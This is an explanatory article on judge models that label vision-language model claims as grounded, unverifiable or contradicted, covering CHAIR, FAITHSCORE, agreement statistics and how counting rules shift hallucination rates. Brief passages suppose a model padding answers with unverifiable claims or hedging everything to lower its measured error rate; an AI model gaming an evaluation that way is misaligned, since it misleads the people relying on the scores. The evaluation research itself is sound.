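# Using a judge model to label visual claims as grounded, unverifiable or contradicted, and how far the labels can be trusted

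## How a second model checks an answer against an image

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. It can caption a photograph, read a value off a chart or answer a question about a street scene. Most large commercial chatbots can now do this. VLMs also hallucinate. They mention objects that are not in the picture or give real objects the wrong colour or number, and these errors read as fluently as the rest of the answer.

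One way to measure the problem is to have a second model, the judge, check the answers of the VLM under test, the answering model. The judge receives the image and one claim from the answer, and labels the claim as grounded (the image shows it is true), contradicted (the image shows it is false) or unverifiable (the image does not settle it). These labels commonly go by other names too, such as supported, contradicted and unknown. Developers use them to report hallucination rates, rank models, filter training data and reward models during training.

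Researchers define hallucination differently. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for text that is inaccurate or inconsistent with the image. *Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) also includes statements that nobody could verify from the image. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates the two kinds. An "intrinsic" object hallucination is an object that is wrong or definitely absent, and an "extrinsic" one is an object whose existence cannot be confirmed from the image. The choice of definition can triple a reported hallucination rate, as the worked example below shows.

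Yes-or-no questions are easy to score because a program can ask the model "Is there a man in this image?" and compare the reply with a stored answer. But people seldom use VLMs that way, and a free-form answer has no single correct wording to compare it with. It may contain a dozen statements, each of which someone has to check against the picture. Jing, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *FAITHSCORE* that an answer to an open question often also includes reasoning and background knowledge, which no image can confirm or refute, so a scorer must first pick out the parts that describe the picture.

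Using a language model as the judge does not help if it has too little information about the image. Prabhu and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of four puppies. The answer being tested is that there are four labradoodle puppies, but the language model scoring it has only a short caption, which mentions four puppies on a light blue rug. The model can confirm the number of puppies but cannot check their breed.

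### From object lists to model judges

Before VLMs, researchers scored image captions by their similarity to captions that people had written. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) showed that this method can score a caption with an invented object above a correct one. For a photograph of a woman on a cell phone, one system wrote that she was sitting on a bench, which was not there, while another system's caption was correct and mentioned no bench. On CIDEr, a standard similarity score, the caption with the invented bench got 0.87 and the correct one got 0.54.

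Their alternative was CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It relies on MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators have outlined every instance of 80 kinds of object. A program splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and uses a list of synonyms to map words to the 80 categories, so that "player" becomes "person". It then looks up which categories the image contains, combining the outlined objects with those that people mentioned in their own captions. Any object in the caption that is missing from this list counts as hallucinated. CHAIR comes in two versions:

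- CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIRs = sentences with a hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

The bench caption mentions a person, a cell phone and a bench. One of these three objects is hallucinated, so the caption's CHAIRi is 1/3. The caption has only one sentence, which contains the hallucinated object, so its CHAIRs is 1.

CHAIR takes little compute, anyone can repeat the calculation, and it is still widely used. But it checks only whether an object is present, so it misses errors in the colour of the phone, the number of people, the words on a sign or who is standing to the left of whom. Such mistakes are not rare. Averaged over eight VLMs, *HALP* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 11.9% for attributes such as colour and 7.9% for objects. In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), people checked about 104,000 machine-written sentences about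 images, and attribute errors were the most common type for many of the models.

Even for objects, CHAIR's matching produces both false alarms and misses. It can flag an object that is in the image but that no annotator recorded, as *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) acknowledges. It also ignores context, and Chen and colleagues had to drop "orange" from their analysis because CHAIR kept treating the colour as a fruit. *VALOR-EVAL* (2024) measured the misses by re-annotating 20 MSCOCO images and counting how many of the truly hallucinated objects each method caught. On one model's captions, CHAIR caught 11%, while a version that used a language model for the matching caught 89%. The sample is tiny, but the gap was also wide on two other models' captions (30% against 90%, and 6% against 82%). A model can also lower its CHAIR score by naming no objects,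 as *OVFact* (2025) notes.

Because of these gaps, researchers began using models as judges. In FAITHSCORE, Jing and colleagues had a language model break the descriptive parts of an answer into small facts about objects, colours, counts and relations, then had a second model check each fact against the image. *Paying More Attention to Image* (2024) used GPT-4V, an OpenAI VLM, as a judge because CHAIR covers only objects. The practice was common by then. The benchmark table in the survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) lists "LLM Assessment" as the metric for several benchmarks.

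### The procedure on one photograph

In an invented example, a photograph of a kitchen shows a red kettle on a stove and two mugs on a table. The table top is in full view, but the space underneath is out of frame. When asked to describe the scene, the answering model writes that the kettle is red, there are three mugs on the table, the tea is Earl Grey and a cat is sleeping under the table.

First, a model splits the answer into claims that can be checked separately. This answer has four. The judge then receives the image with one claim at a time and labels each claim.

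| Claim | What the photograph shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle is red. | A red kettle | Grounded |
| There are three mugs on the table. | Two mugs, with the whole table top visible | Contradicted |
| The tea is Earl Grey. | Nothing that identifies the tea | Unverifiable |
| A cat is sleeping under the table. | Nothing: that space is out of frame | Unverifiable |

Finally, a program counts the labels. Of the four claims, one is grounded, one is contradicted and two are unverifiable. If only contradicted claims count as hallucinations, the hallucination rate is 25%. If unverifiable claims count too, it is 75%. If unverifiable claims are left out of the calculation, one of the two remaining claims is contradicted and the rate is 50%. All three rates come from the same answer and the same judge, and the boundaries between the labels are also disputed.

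CHAIR would have handled this answer differently. Its 80 categories do not include kettles or tea. If its synonym list maps "mug" to "cup", the answer mentions three objects in those categories: a cup, a table and a cat. Cups and a table are present and no annotator recorded a cat, so CHAIRi is 1/3. CHAIR flags only the cat, which the photograph can neither confirm nor rule out, and misses the error in the number of mugs.

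*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model follows the image when the image conflicts with a text or with what the model learned in training, and uses a procedure close to this one. A judge extracts the claims, skipping matters of opinion and style, and labels each one supported, contradicted or unknown. When it checks a claim against an image, it must also describe the visual evidence for its verdict. The support rate is the share of all claims that are supported, and the refutation rate is the share that are contradicted. Unknown claims count only in the denominator, so claims that can't be checked because an image is blurry aren't treated as errors. The judge also states its confidence from 0 to 1, and a separate rate counts only contradictions with a confidence of at least 0.8. Optionally, Tang and colleagues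 run the judge several times and take the majority verdict, with ties labelled unknown.

### How to measure whether a judge is right

To test a judge, researchers ask people to label the same claims and usually take the majority label as the reference. A confusion matrix then shows how often the judge gave each label to claims with each reference label. The example below uses invented data for 100 claims.

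| Human reference label | Judge: grounded | Judge: unverifiable | Judge: contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 75 | 3 | 2 | 80 |
| Unverifiable | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Contradicted | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 9 | 6 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of claims on which the judge and the people chose the same label. Here it is 75 + 5 + 4 = 84 out of 100, or 84%. That is only 4 percentage points above the 80% that a judge would reach by calling every claim grounded without looking at anything.

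Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each side uses each label. In the table it is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.09 + 0.10 × 0.06, or 0.695, so kappa is 0.145 ÷ 0.305, about 0.48. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and the judge that always answers "grounded" gets 0. Chance agreement is lower when the labels are used more evenly. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness* (2026), which labels steps of reasoning as supported, unsupported or unverifiable, reports 86% agreement between people and automatic labels and a kappa of 0.79. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about one third, which is what three equally common labels would give. Its agreement is only two percentage points higher than the invented judge's, but its kappa is far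 higher.

Recall for a label is the share of claims with that true label that the judge labels correctly. People marked ten claims as contradicted and the judge caught four of them, so its recall for contradicted claims is 40%. For grounded claims, it is 75 out of 80, or 94%. Recall for contradicted claims matters most to a user who wants to catch hallucinations, and percent agreement doesn't show it.

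Some judges return a score instead of a label. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that such a judge scores a random correct claim above a random incorrect one. Suppose three correct claims score 90, 80 and 40, and two incorrect ones score 60 and 30. The correct claim has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with an average of 50% for random scores.

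Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, such as people's and a judge's rankings of a set of models. Spearman's version runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If people rank four models A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D, the correlation is 0.8. The same measure works for ratings of single answers. Jing and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings of how faithful answers were to their images. They found a Spearman correlation of 0.19 for CHAIR and 0.38 for FAITHSCORE, which checks answers claim by claim. Even the higher figure means the scores only loosely match human ratings.

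### A judge of the same kind

The judge can catch an error only where it reads the image more accurately than the answering model did. But the judge is usually a VLM too, often with a similar design and similar training data. Suppose the answering model in the kitchen example mistook a reflection in the kettle for a third mug. A judge that makes the same mistake will label the claim of three mugs grounded, and the hallucination rate will not include the error.

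There is good evidence that a judge model can struggle to find errors in its own answers. Saito and colleagues asked VLMs to score sentences written by themselves and by other VLMs, and measured how well the scores separated correct sentences from incorrect ones. Google's Gemini-3-Pro reached an AUROC of 83.0% on captions by Llama-4, an open model from Meta. Llama-4 reached only 59.9% on the same captions, although it reached 80.8% on those of ShareGPT, a weaker model. Errors made by better models are also harder to detect. GPT-5-mini scored 81.5% on ShareGPT's captions, where 26.6% of sentences contained an error, and 64.1% on GPT-5's, where 6.5% did. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, but they write the answers as well as judge them, so a stronger judge may face subtler mistakes.

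Models from different developers also share weaknesses. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of an image that a question was about and measured how much a VLM's next-word prediction changed. Often it barely changed. This tended to happen on the same images for different models, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.51 for pairs from the same family and 0.37 for pairs from different families. Zhang tested question answering rather than judging, but a verdict on a claim is also a short answer about an image, so the pattern seems likely to carry over.

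Work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If that holds for VLMs, a more capable judge will miss fewer things overall, but a capable answering model will also have missed a larger share of them.

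The obvious precaution is to choose a judge as different as possible from the models under test. *VLTest* (2026) uses one from a different model family, with a different vision encoder (the component that turns an image into numbers). This should help, but Zhang's correlation of 0.37 between families suggests that the judge and the models will still share some blind spots.

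## What the three labels mean and where they blur

The three labels predate VLMs and come from natural language inference, the task of deciding what one sentence, the premise, implies about another, the hypothesis. The premise can entail the hypothesis, contradict it or do neither, and researchers call the last case neutral. When a judge checks an answer against a photograph, the photograph is the premise and each claim is a hypothesis.

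### From sentence pairs to photographs

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 sentence pairs with these labels. They showed crowdworkers a photo's caption without the photo and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true. A caption about puppies running to catch a stick might be true, because the original gives neither the dogs' age nor their reason for running. A caption about pets sitting on a couch is definitely false, because the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

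Even "definitely false" depends on assuming that both sentences describe the same event. Without that assumption, a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific doesn't contradict one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. Labellers who never assume this will find almost no contradictions, while those who always do will mark even unrelated sentences as contradictory, such as one about a Supreme Court appointment and one about somebody's lunch. Bowman and colleagues reduced the problem by having both sentences describe one photographed scene. A judge of visual claims relies on the same assumption when it takes "the kettle" to mean the kettle in the picture.

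Xie, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Entailment*, made the photograph itself the premise and defined the labels by the evidence in it:

- Entailment: the image contains enough evidence to conclude that the sentence is true.
- Contradiction: the image contains enough evidence to conclude that the sentence is false.
- Neutral: every other case.

The natural language inference labels entailment, contradiction and neutral correspond to grounded, contradicted and unverifiable. A claim is neutral if it fails the tests for the other two labels, so claims about an object behind a closed door, the text on a blurred sign and someone's motives all get the same label.

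Xie and colleagues built their dataset, SNLI-VE, by replacing each caption in the earlier sentence pairs with its photo and keeping the old labels. But a photo shows more than its caption does. The caption about the dogs leaves their age open, while the photo may show plainly that they are old. *Visual Entailment Task for Visually-Grounded Language Learning*, the 2018 paper that introduced the task, warned that some neutral and contradiction labels might change for this reason. *e-SNLI-VE* (2020) reports a check of 150 random neutral examples, of which 30.6% had the wrong label. An earlier check of 171 examples had found about 31%. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) cites a higher figure, 39% of the neutral labels in the validation and test sets. A claim that is unverifiable from a caption may be easy to verify from the image, so labels made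 with one kind of evidence do not reliably carry over to another.

Text fact-checking uses three similar labels. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) wrote 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and annotators labelled each one supported, refuted or "not enough info". For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that served as evidence. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) says the main difference from natural language inference is that a system must first find the evidence, which adds another way to fail. The best system that Thorne and colleagues built chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, but it chose the right label and also found the right evidence for only 31.87%. A judge of visual claims is given the image, but it still has to look at the right part, and a correct label does not prove that it did.

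M-HalDetect, a dataset of about 16,000 detailed annotations of image descriptions, is an early version of this labeling for VLM answers. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, used it to train models that detect hallucinations. According to *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025), they trained one version with two labels, accurate and hallucinated, and another with a third label, analytical, for subjective analysis. Analytical only partly overlaps with unverifiable. It covers "The kitchen looks inviting", but "The tea is Earl Grey" is a factual claim that the photo cannot confirm, and it doesn't clearly fit accurate, hallucinated or analytical.

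### Hard cases in the kitchen photograph

A missing object is evidence against a claim only if the photo would show the object if it were there. The area must be in view, the object must be large enough to see and nothing may block it. Suppose the answering model in the kitchen example writes that there is a teapot on the table. The tabletop is in full view and a teapot on it would be visible, but the photo shows none, so the claim is contradicted. The same reasoning fails for a teaspoon, which could be lying behind a mug. The condition also applies to claims about number. The claim of three mugs is contradicted because the two visible mugs could not hide a third.

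The cat under the table is harder to label because the claim has two readings. It could be about the kitchen, in which case the photo neither confirms it nor rules it out, or about what the photo shows, in which case it is false. The user asked for a description of the photo, which favours the second reading, but the worked example used the first and labelled the cat unverifiable. *VEglue* (2024), a paper on testing visual entailment systems, illustrates contradiction with a picture of a boy alone and a sentence that mentions a boy and a girl. A girl could be standing just outside the frame, so that label makes sense only if the sentence is about who is in the picture. Under that reading, the cat is contradicted too. Annotation guidelines need to choose one reading, because it determines the label of every invented object that could be just out of view.

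A small detail may look unverifiable only because the judge received a shrunken copy of the image. If the answering model writes that the kettle's dial is set to 90 degrees and the judge sees a smear of pixels, the number may still be legible in the original file. The claim is unverifiable if the number is illegible there too, but otherwise the original can show whether the claim is true.

Some claims need outside knowledge to check. Someone who knows kettles might recognise this one as a 1950s model from its shape, while others could not date it. Sources disagree on whether to allow such knowledge. Bowman and colleagues told their crowdworkers to use the caption and what they knew about the world. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, had judge models check claims from machine-written captions and told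 them not to use outside knowledge. The claim that the kettle is from the 1950s could be grounded under the first rule and unverifiable under the second. Neither rule works if taken literally. Recognising a kettle at all takes some knowledge of the world, and a judge that may use everything it knows can label claims from memory without consulting the image.

A judge restricted to visible evidence would also have to label some false statements unverifiable. *ENTRAP-VL* (Goyal, Das and colleagues, 2026) separates statements that are false of the pictured scene but possible elsewhere from statements that are false everywhere. One of its pictures shows a doormat that reads "welcome". The picture is enough to refute the statement that the mat reads "departure", but refuting the statement that the mat reduces people's weight when they step on it requires knowledge of the world. The judge would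 have to call the second statement unverifiable, although any fact-checker would call it false.

Hedges blur the labels too. "The tea may be Earl Grey" is literally true as long as the photo does not rule it out, so a judge could reasonably label it grounded. Without the "may", the claim is unverifiable. "There may be three mugs on the table" is contradicted with or without the "may", because the photo rules it out. Hedges are common. When Oh and colleagues asked a captioning model simply for a detailed description of each of 4,494 images, 55.8% of the captions contained "likely" and 39.8% contained "appears to". The label can therefore depend on whether a model keeps the hedge when it splits the answer into claims.

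Intentions are usually unverifiable. *VEglue* gives the example of a girl and a boy who are "waiting for their father", which a picture of two children cannot show. Moods are less clear, because a smile is some evidence of happiness. In one pair from Bowman and colleagues, the premise describes a smiling woman in a costume with an umbrella, and the hypothesis says she is happy and wearing a fairy costume. Three of the five labels were neutral, one was entailment and one was contradiction. Claims about lighting seem to leave similar room for interpretation. When Oh and colleagues had people check a sample of claims from their own captions, 6 of 13 judgments about lighting were "yes" and none was "no". For claims about the camera, such as framing, all 16 were "yes".

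### When the image cannot settle a claim and when the judge cannot tell

A claim is unverifiable if nobody could settle it from the image, however carefully they looked, such as a claim about what kind of tea is in a mug. A judge may also fail to reach a verdict on a claim that the image does settle, such as the reading on a small dial, because it received a low-resolution copy, does not recognize the object or cannot follow a complicated spatial description. Many schemes give both situations the same label, although a better judge can help only with the second.

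*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness* shows how the two get mixed. It checks the reasoning steps of models that answer questions about videos or navigate buildings, using object detectors and action recognisers in place of a VLM. On average, 14.2% of steps were unverifiable, for these reasons:

| Reason | Share of unverifiable steps | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract claim | 42% | 6.0% |
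| Something blocks the view | 31% | 4.4% |
| Unclear reference | 18% | 2.6% |
| Complex relation | 9% | 1.3% |

Only a blocked view is clearly a limit of the images. An unclear reference is a fault in the wording, and a complex relation may be too hard for the detectors. The detectors also recognise only 400 actions and the 80 kinds of object in MSCOCO, and claims about anything else count as unverifiable. MSCOCO does not include kettles, so such a system would label "The kettle is red" unverifiable even with the kettle in plain sight.

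More evidence can also make a claim verifiable. For example, a navigating model's claim that it has just turned left is hard to confirm from ordinary video frames. The researchers added depth maps, measurements of motion between frames and records of the camera's position, and could then check 78% of the claims about the model's own movement.

In one study, people answered "uncertain" more often than judge models did. Oh and colleagues asked seven volunteers to compare claims with images from CC12M, a public image collection. For captions the team had generated, the volunteers answered "uncertain" in 22 of 111 judgments, or 19.8%. Two judge models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, checked all 68,019 claims extracted from those captions. Subtracting their published support and error rates from 100% leaves about 1% of claims as "uncertain" for Qwen and 3% for Gemma.

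The comparison is rough because the human sample is small and was not weighted to match the mix of claims given to the judges. But the volunteers also failed to confirm 7 of 27 judgments about objects and attributes, the most ordinary kinds of claim, so the mix probably does not explain the whole gap. Either the judges detected details that the volunteers could not, or the judges gave firm verdicts that the image did not support.

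Some evidence suggests that judges give firm verdicts too often. For claims about written text, where illegible details should be common, each judge answered "uncertain" in fewer than 2% of cases. Yet the two judges disagreed on 12.4% of the text claims from CC12M captions, so most of those disagreements must be a "yes" from one judge and a "no" from the other. In each such case, at least one of the verdicts was wrong.

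Scoring rules can also blur the labels. Tang and colleagues' procedure can run a judge several times, and it labels a tie "unknown", even though a tie only shows that the runs disagreed. It would be cleaner to record ties and refusals separately, and to have the judge give a reason whenever it calls a claim unverifiable: the object is out of frame, hidden or too small, or the claim depends on outside knowledge. People could then check those reasons.

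### Which claims belong in the denominator

With G grounded, U unverifiable and C contradicted claims, there are three common ways to calculate a hallucination rate:

| Treatment of unverifiable claims | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Count them only in the denominator | C ÷ (G + U + C) |
| Exclude them | C ÷ (G + C) |
| Count them as hallucinations | (U + C) ÷ (G + U + C) |

Tang and colleagues count unverifiable claims only in the denominator. The step-level study excludes them by default, and Saito and colleagues left out sentences that annotators had marked "unknown". Prabhu and colleagues count them as hallucinations. Similarly, in work on text, *TRUE* (2022), which re-evaluates methods for checking factual consistency, treats FEVER's supported claims as consistent and all the others as inconsistent.

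Oh and colleagues merge some unverifiable claims with contradicted ones before counting. They tell the judge to answer "no" when the image contradicts a claim or doesn't visibly support it, and "uncertain" when the detail is too fine, hidden, unreadable or ambiguous. The Earl Grey claim could therefore get a "no", just like the claim of three mugs. Undoing this merge requires running the judge again, whereas a reader can undo a merge made in the later arithmetic by going back to the three counts.

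The human judgments from the same audit show how much the choice can change a result. Volunteers checked captions from the team's method and from three public caption sets. The first three number columns below are their counts. The other three are calculated with the formulas, treating "yes" as grounded, "uncertain" as unverifiable and "no" as contradicted. The rates over all judgments include five in which the volunteer declined to answer or marked the claim as not visual.

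| Caption set | Yes | Uncertain | No | Denominator only | Excluded | Counted as hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | 87 | 22 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 33 | 10 | 2 | 4.3% | 5.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14 | 5 | 1 | 5.0% | 6.7% | 30.0% |
| PixelProse | 23 | 9 | 6 | 15.4% | 20.7% | 38.5% |

The four sets are in the same order in every column, but each public set has only one to six "no" answers, so the order could easily change in a larger sample. The rates vary widely between columns. For the team's own captions, the hallucination rate is either zero or one in five judgments, depending on the column.

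In *ZoomCap*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a smaller effect in an unusual test. To measure how much visual information a caption carries, they had an image generator draw a new picture from each caption alone. Two judges then checked each caption's claims against the new picture and labelled them supported, unsupported or unverifiable. The test covered 250 photographs with captions from three sources.

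| Caption source | Support, unverifiable claims excluded | Support, unverifiable claims charged to the caption |
|---|---|---|
| ZoomCap | 92.3% | 88.8% |
| ScaleCap | 93.6% | 90.7% |
| ShareGPT4V | 95.7% | 93.4% |

The order again does not change. The stricter rate is the lenient rate multiplied by the share of claims that the judges could decide, which implies that roughly 3.8%, 3.1% and 2.4% of claims were unverifiable. ZoomCap loses the most because its longer captions contain more details that the generated picture leaves unclear. None of these figures measures how truthful the captions are. ZoomCap's captions had the highest support when checked against the original photographs with unverifiable claims excluded, at 93.8%, and ShareGPT4V's had the lowest, at 81.4%.

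Rankings were also stable in the step-level study. Treating unverifiable steps as unsupported, or giving them a neutral score, produced nearly the same order of models as excluding them, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But the study's eight models differed widely, with the share of steps containing an unsupported claim ranging from 16.2% to 34.1% on one benchmark.

When models score closer together, the way unverifiable claims are counted can reverse their ranking. Suppose two models each make 100 claims. Model A has 80 grounded, 10 unverifiable and 10 contradicted claims. Model B has 70 grounded, 25 unverifiable and 5 contradicted, so it misreads the image less often but makes more claims that the image can't confirm or refute. If unverifiable claims are excluded, A's hallucination rate is 11.1% and B's is 6.7%. If they count as hallucinations, A's rate is 20% and B's is 30%.

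The choice also affects what a model gains by padding its answers. The original kitchen answer had one grounded, one contradicted and two unverifiable claims. Suppose the model adds ten more unverifiable claims about the owner's habits and the weather outside. If unverifiable claims count only in the denominator, the hallucination rate falls from 25% to 7%, although the answer is no more accurate. If they are excluded, the rate stays at 50%. If they count as hallucinations, it rises from 75% to 93%. Counting them as hallucinations discourages padding but also penalises reasonable inferences and useful background knowledge, which some users want.

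### What the third label adds and what it costs

A yes-or-no label groups the Earl Grey claim with the three-mugs claim, although they come from different errors. The model that counted three mugs misread the picture and needs better vision, while the one that named the tea went beyond its evidence and might only need to be more cautious. With three labels, a developer can see which problem is more common, and a reader can calculate any of the three rates.

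Adding a third label lowers agreement. Xie and colleagues note that "neutral" makes their task harder than yes-or-no questions, because a model must also recognise when the evidence is inconclusive. People find this harder too. Bowman and colleagues collected five labels for each of about 57,000 sentence pairs. At least three labels matched for 98% of the pairs, but all five matched for only 58%. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement related to Cohen's kappa but for more than two labellers, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Labellers comparing sentences with images, rather than with other sentences, would also have to agree on what is visible.

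Judge models also disagree with each other. The two judges that Shi and colleagues used gave the same verdict on 93.3% of claims about the generated pictures, but on only 87.7% of claims about the original photographs. They also differed on which claims were decidable. One of the main results measures how many claims are both true of the photograph and visible in the generated picture. ZoomCap's score on this measure fell from 90.9% to 88.0% when the team averaged the two judges' scores for each claim and counted a claim as decidable if either judge had reached a verdict, but the ranking of the three caption sources did not change.

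Going back to two labels would solve only part of the problem. Merging unverifiable with contradicted removes disputes over which of the two applies to the cat, but disputes over whether a smile makes "happy" grounded or unverifiable would remain as disputes between yes and no. It is therefore usually better to collect all three labels and publish the count and agreement for each, because a single overall agreement figure can hide how unreliable the unverifiable label is.

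## Splitting an answer into claims

All the hallucination rates above count claims, so they depend on where one claim ends and the next begins. Suppose the answering model describes the kitchen photograph in one sentence: "A red kettle is on the stove and three mugs are on the table." The photo shows two mugs, so the sentence contains one error. How much of the answer is wrong depends on the unit:

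| Unit | Number in the answer | Contradicted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Clause | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Single fact | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |

The eight facts are that there is a stove, a kettle, a table and some mugs, that the kettle is red, that it is on the stove, that the mugs are on the table and that there are three of them. A model that recognises a kitchen will get most of these right, so counting them separately makes an error affect the score less. Scoring by sentence has the opposite fault, because a sentence with one wrong detail counts the same as one that is entirely wrong.

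The gap is smaller in real data, but still large. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, had GPT-4o check descriptions of 500 photographs claim by claim. For LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, 87.8% of the descriptions contained at least one error. But only about a third of its individual claims were wrong, judging by the published results for a baseline that discards claims at random. The paper's abstract gives 87.8% as the error rate for claims, which is more than twice that estimate.

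Longer answers widen the gap between the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers that contain an error. If 5% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty has a 64% chance.

Splitting has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York. It can be split into one claim per state, but also further, into claims such as "California exists". Li and colleagues partly avoid the problem by adding up penalties, with three points for a wrong or invented object and one for any other error. They don't divide the total by the number of claims, so trivial true claims don't lower it, although long answers have more room for errors.

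### FAITHSCORE step by step

FAITHSCORE, the 2023 metric by Jing and colleagues, was an early attempt to score free-form VLM answers by the claim. It works in four steps:

1. ChatGPT cuts the answer at its punctuation marks and labels each piece descriptive or analytical. In "The image features a white bird, which is likely a swan", the first piece is descriptive and the second is analytical. Only descriptive pieces go on to the next step.
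2. ChatGPT turns those pieces into facts of five types: objects, relations, colours, counts and other attributes. A red velvet couch with a cat lying on it yields five facts: there is a couch, there is a cat, the cat is on the couch, the couch is red and the couch is velvet.
3. A visual model receives the image and one fact at a time, and answers yes or no to whether the statement is right.
4. A program calculates the share of facts that got a "yes".

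The formula is:

FAITHSCORE = Σ wᵢ · s(eᵢ, I) ÷ n

Here n is the number of facts, and s(eᵢ, I) is 1 if the visual model confirms fact eᵢ from image I and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wᵢ could make some facts count more than others, but Jing and colleagues set every weight to 1. The kitchen sentence above would score 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875. A fact can score 0 either because the image contradicts it or because the image doesn't settle it, so the score doesn't separate contradicted claims from unverifiable ones.

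The first step removes analytical text, which made up nearly half of the pieces in the answers that people annotated. ChatGPT's labels matched the human ones for 90.7% of 1,382 pieces. The best visual model, LLaVA-1.5, gave the right verdict on 85.1% of 1,380 facts.

The metric's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.38, as the first section reported. Its Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, was 0.48. This rose to 0.58 when Jing and colleagues used facts that annotators had corrected. Replacing BLIP-2, a weaker visual model, with LLaVA-1.5 had raised it only from 0.42 to 0.48, so correcting the claims helped more than this change of judge. These results are from 2023, and both ChatGPT and the visual models have since improved greatly. The human ratings also came from a rule based on the share of false facts in each answer, so the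 correlations measure how well the program reproduces people's counts of claims, but not whether counting claims is the right way to judge an answer.

Jing and colleagues also calculated a sentence-level version: one minus the share of descriptive pieces that contain a hallucination. On 1,000 images, it reversed the order of three of the six models:

| Model | Score by claim | Score by sentence piece |
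|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.836 | 0.704 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.809 | 0.724 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 0.717 | 0.729 |

The differences in the last column are small, but if a paper reported only one of these two columns, the ranking would depend on which one.

### Extraction rules that change the counts

*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) deletes doubtful claims from an answer to keep the expected share of false ones below a chosen limit. Under its prompt for extracting claims, the extraction model must put one fact in each claim, replace pronouns with the things they refer to, and add nothing. Two other rules directly affect the labels. The model must omit interpretive claims that the image cannot verify, such as "the scene is dynamic", and it must restate hedged claims as flat assertions, dropping phrases such as "appears to" and "might be".

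Suppose the answering model writes that the kettle is red, that there may be three mugs on the table, that the tea is possibly Earl Grey and that the kitchen feels inviting. A judge that takes hedges literally will label the Earl Grey claim grounded. The table shows how the two rules change the counts and the three hallucination rates from the previous section.

| Rules applied | Grounded | Unverifiable | Contradicted | Denominator only | Excluded | Counted as hallucinations |
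|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| Omit interpretation | 2 | 0 | 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Drop hedges | 1 | 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 67% |

Every row uses the same answer, photo and judge. If unverifiable claims count as hallucinations, changing only the extraction rules can move the hallucination rate from 33% to 75%.

One good reason to drop hedges is that a claim like "The tea is possibly Earl Grey" is nearly always true, so checking it reveals little, and a model could avoid most criticism by adding "possibly" to everything. But dropping hedges also removes honest uncertainty, so "There may be a cat under the table" gets the same label as "There is a cat under the table." FAITHSCORE discards "which is likely a swan" as analysis, whereas *IntroConformal*'s rule would turn it into "The bird is a swan" and send it to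 the judge.

To apply the omission rule, the extraction model has to guess which claims the image could confirm or refute, because its prompt contains the answer but not the image. Any unverifiable claims it keeps count as errors, since Atabuzzaman and colleagues tell the labelling model to answer "false" when a claim is wrong or not visually verifiable. An answer is therefore not penalised for calling the kitchen inviting, but suggesting Earl Grey counts as an error.

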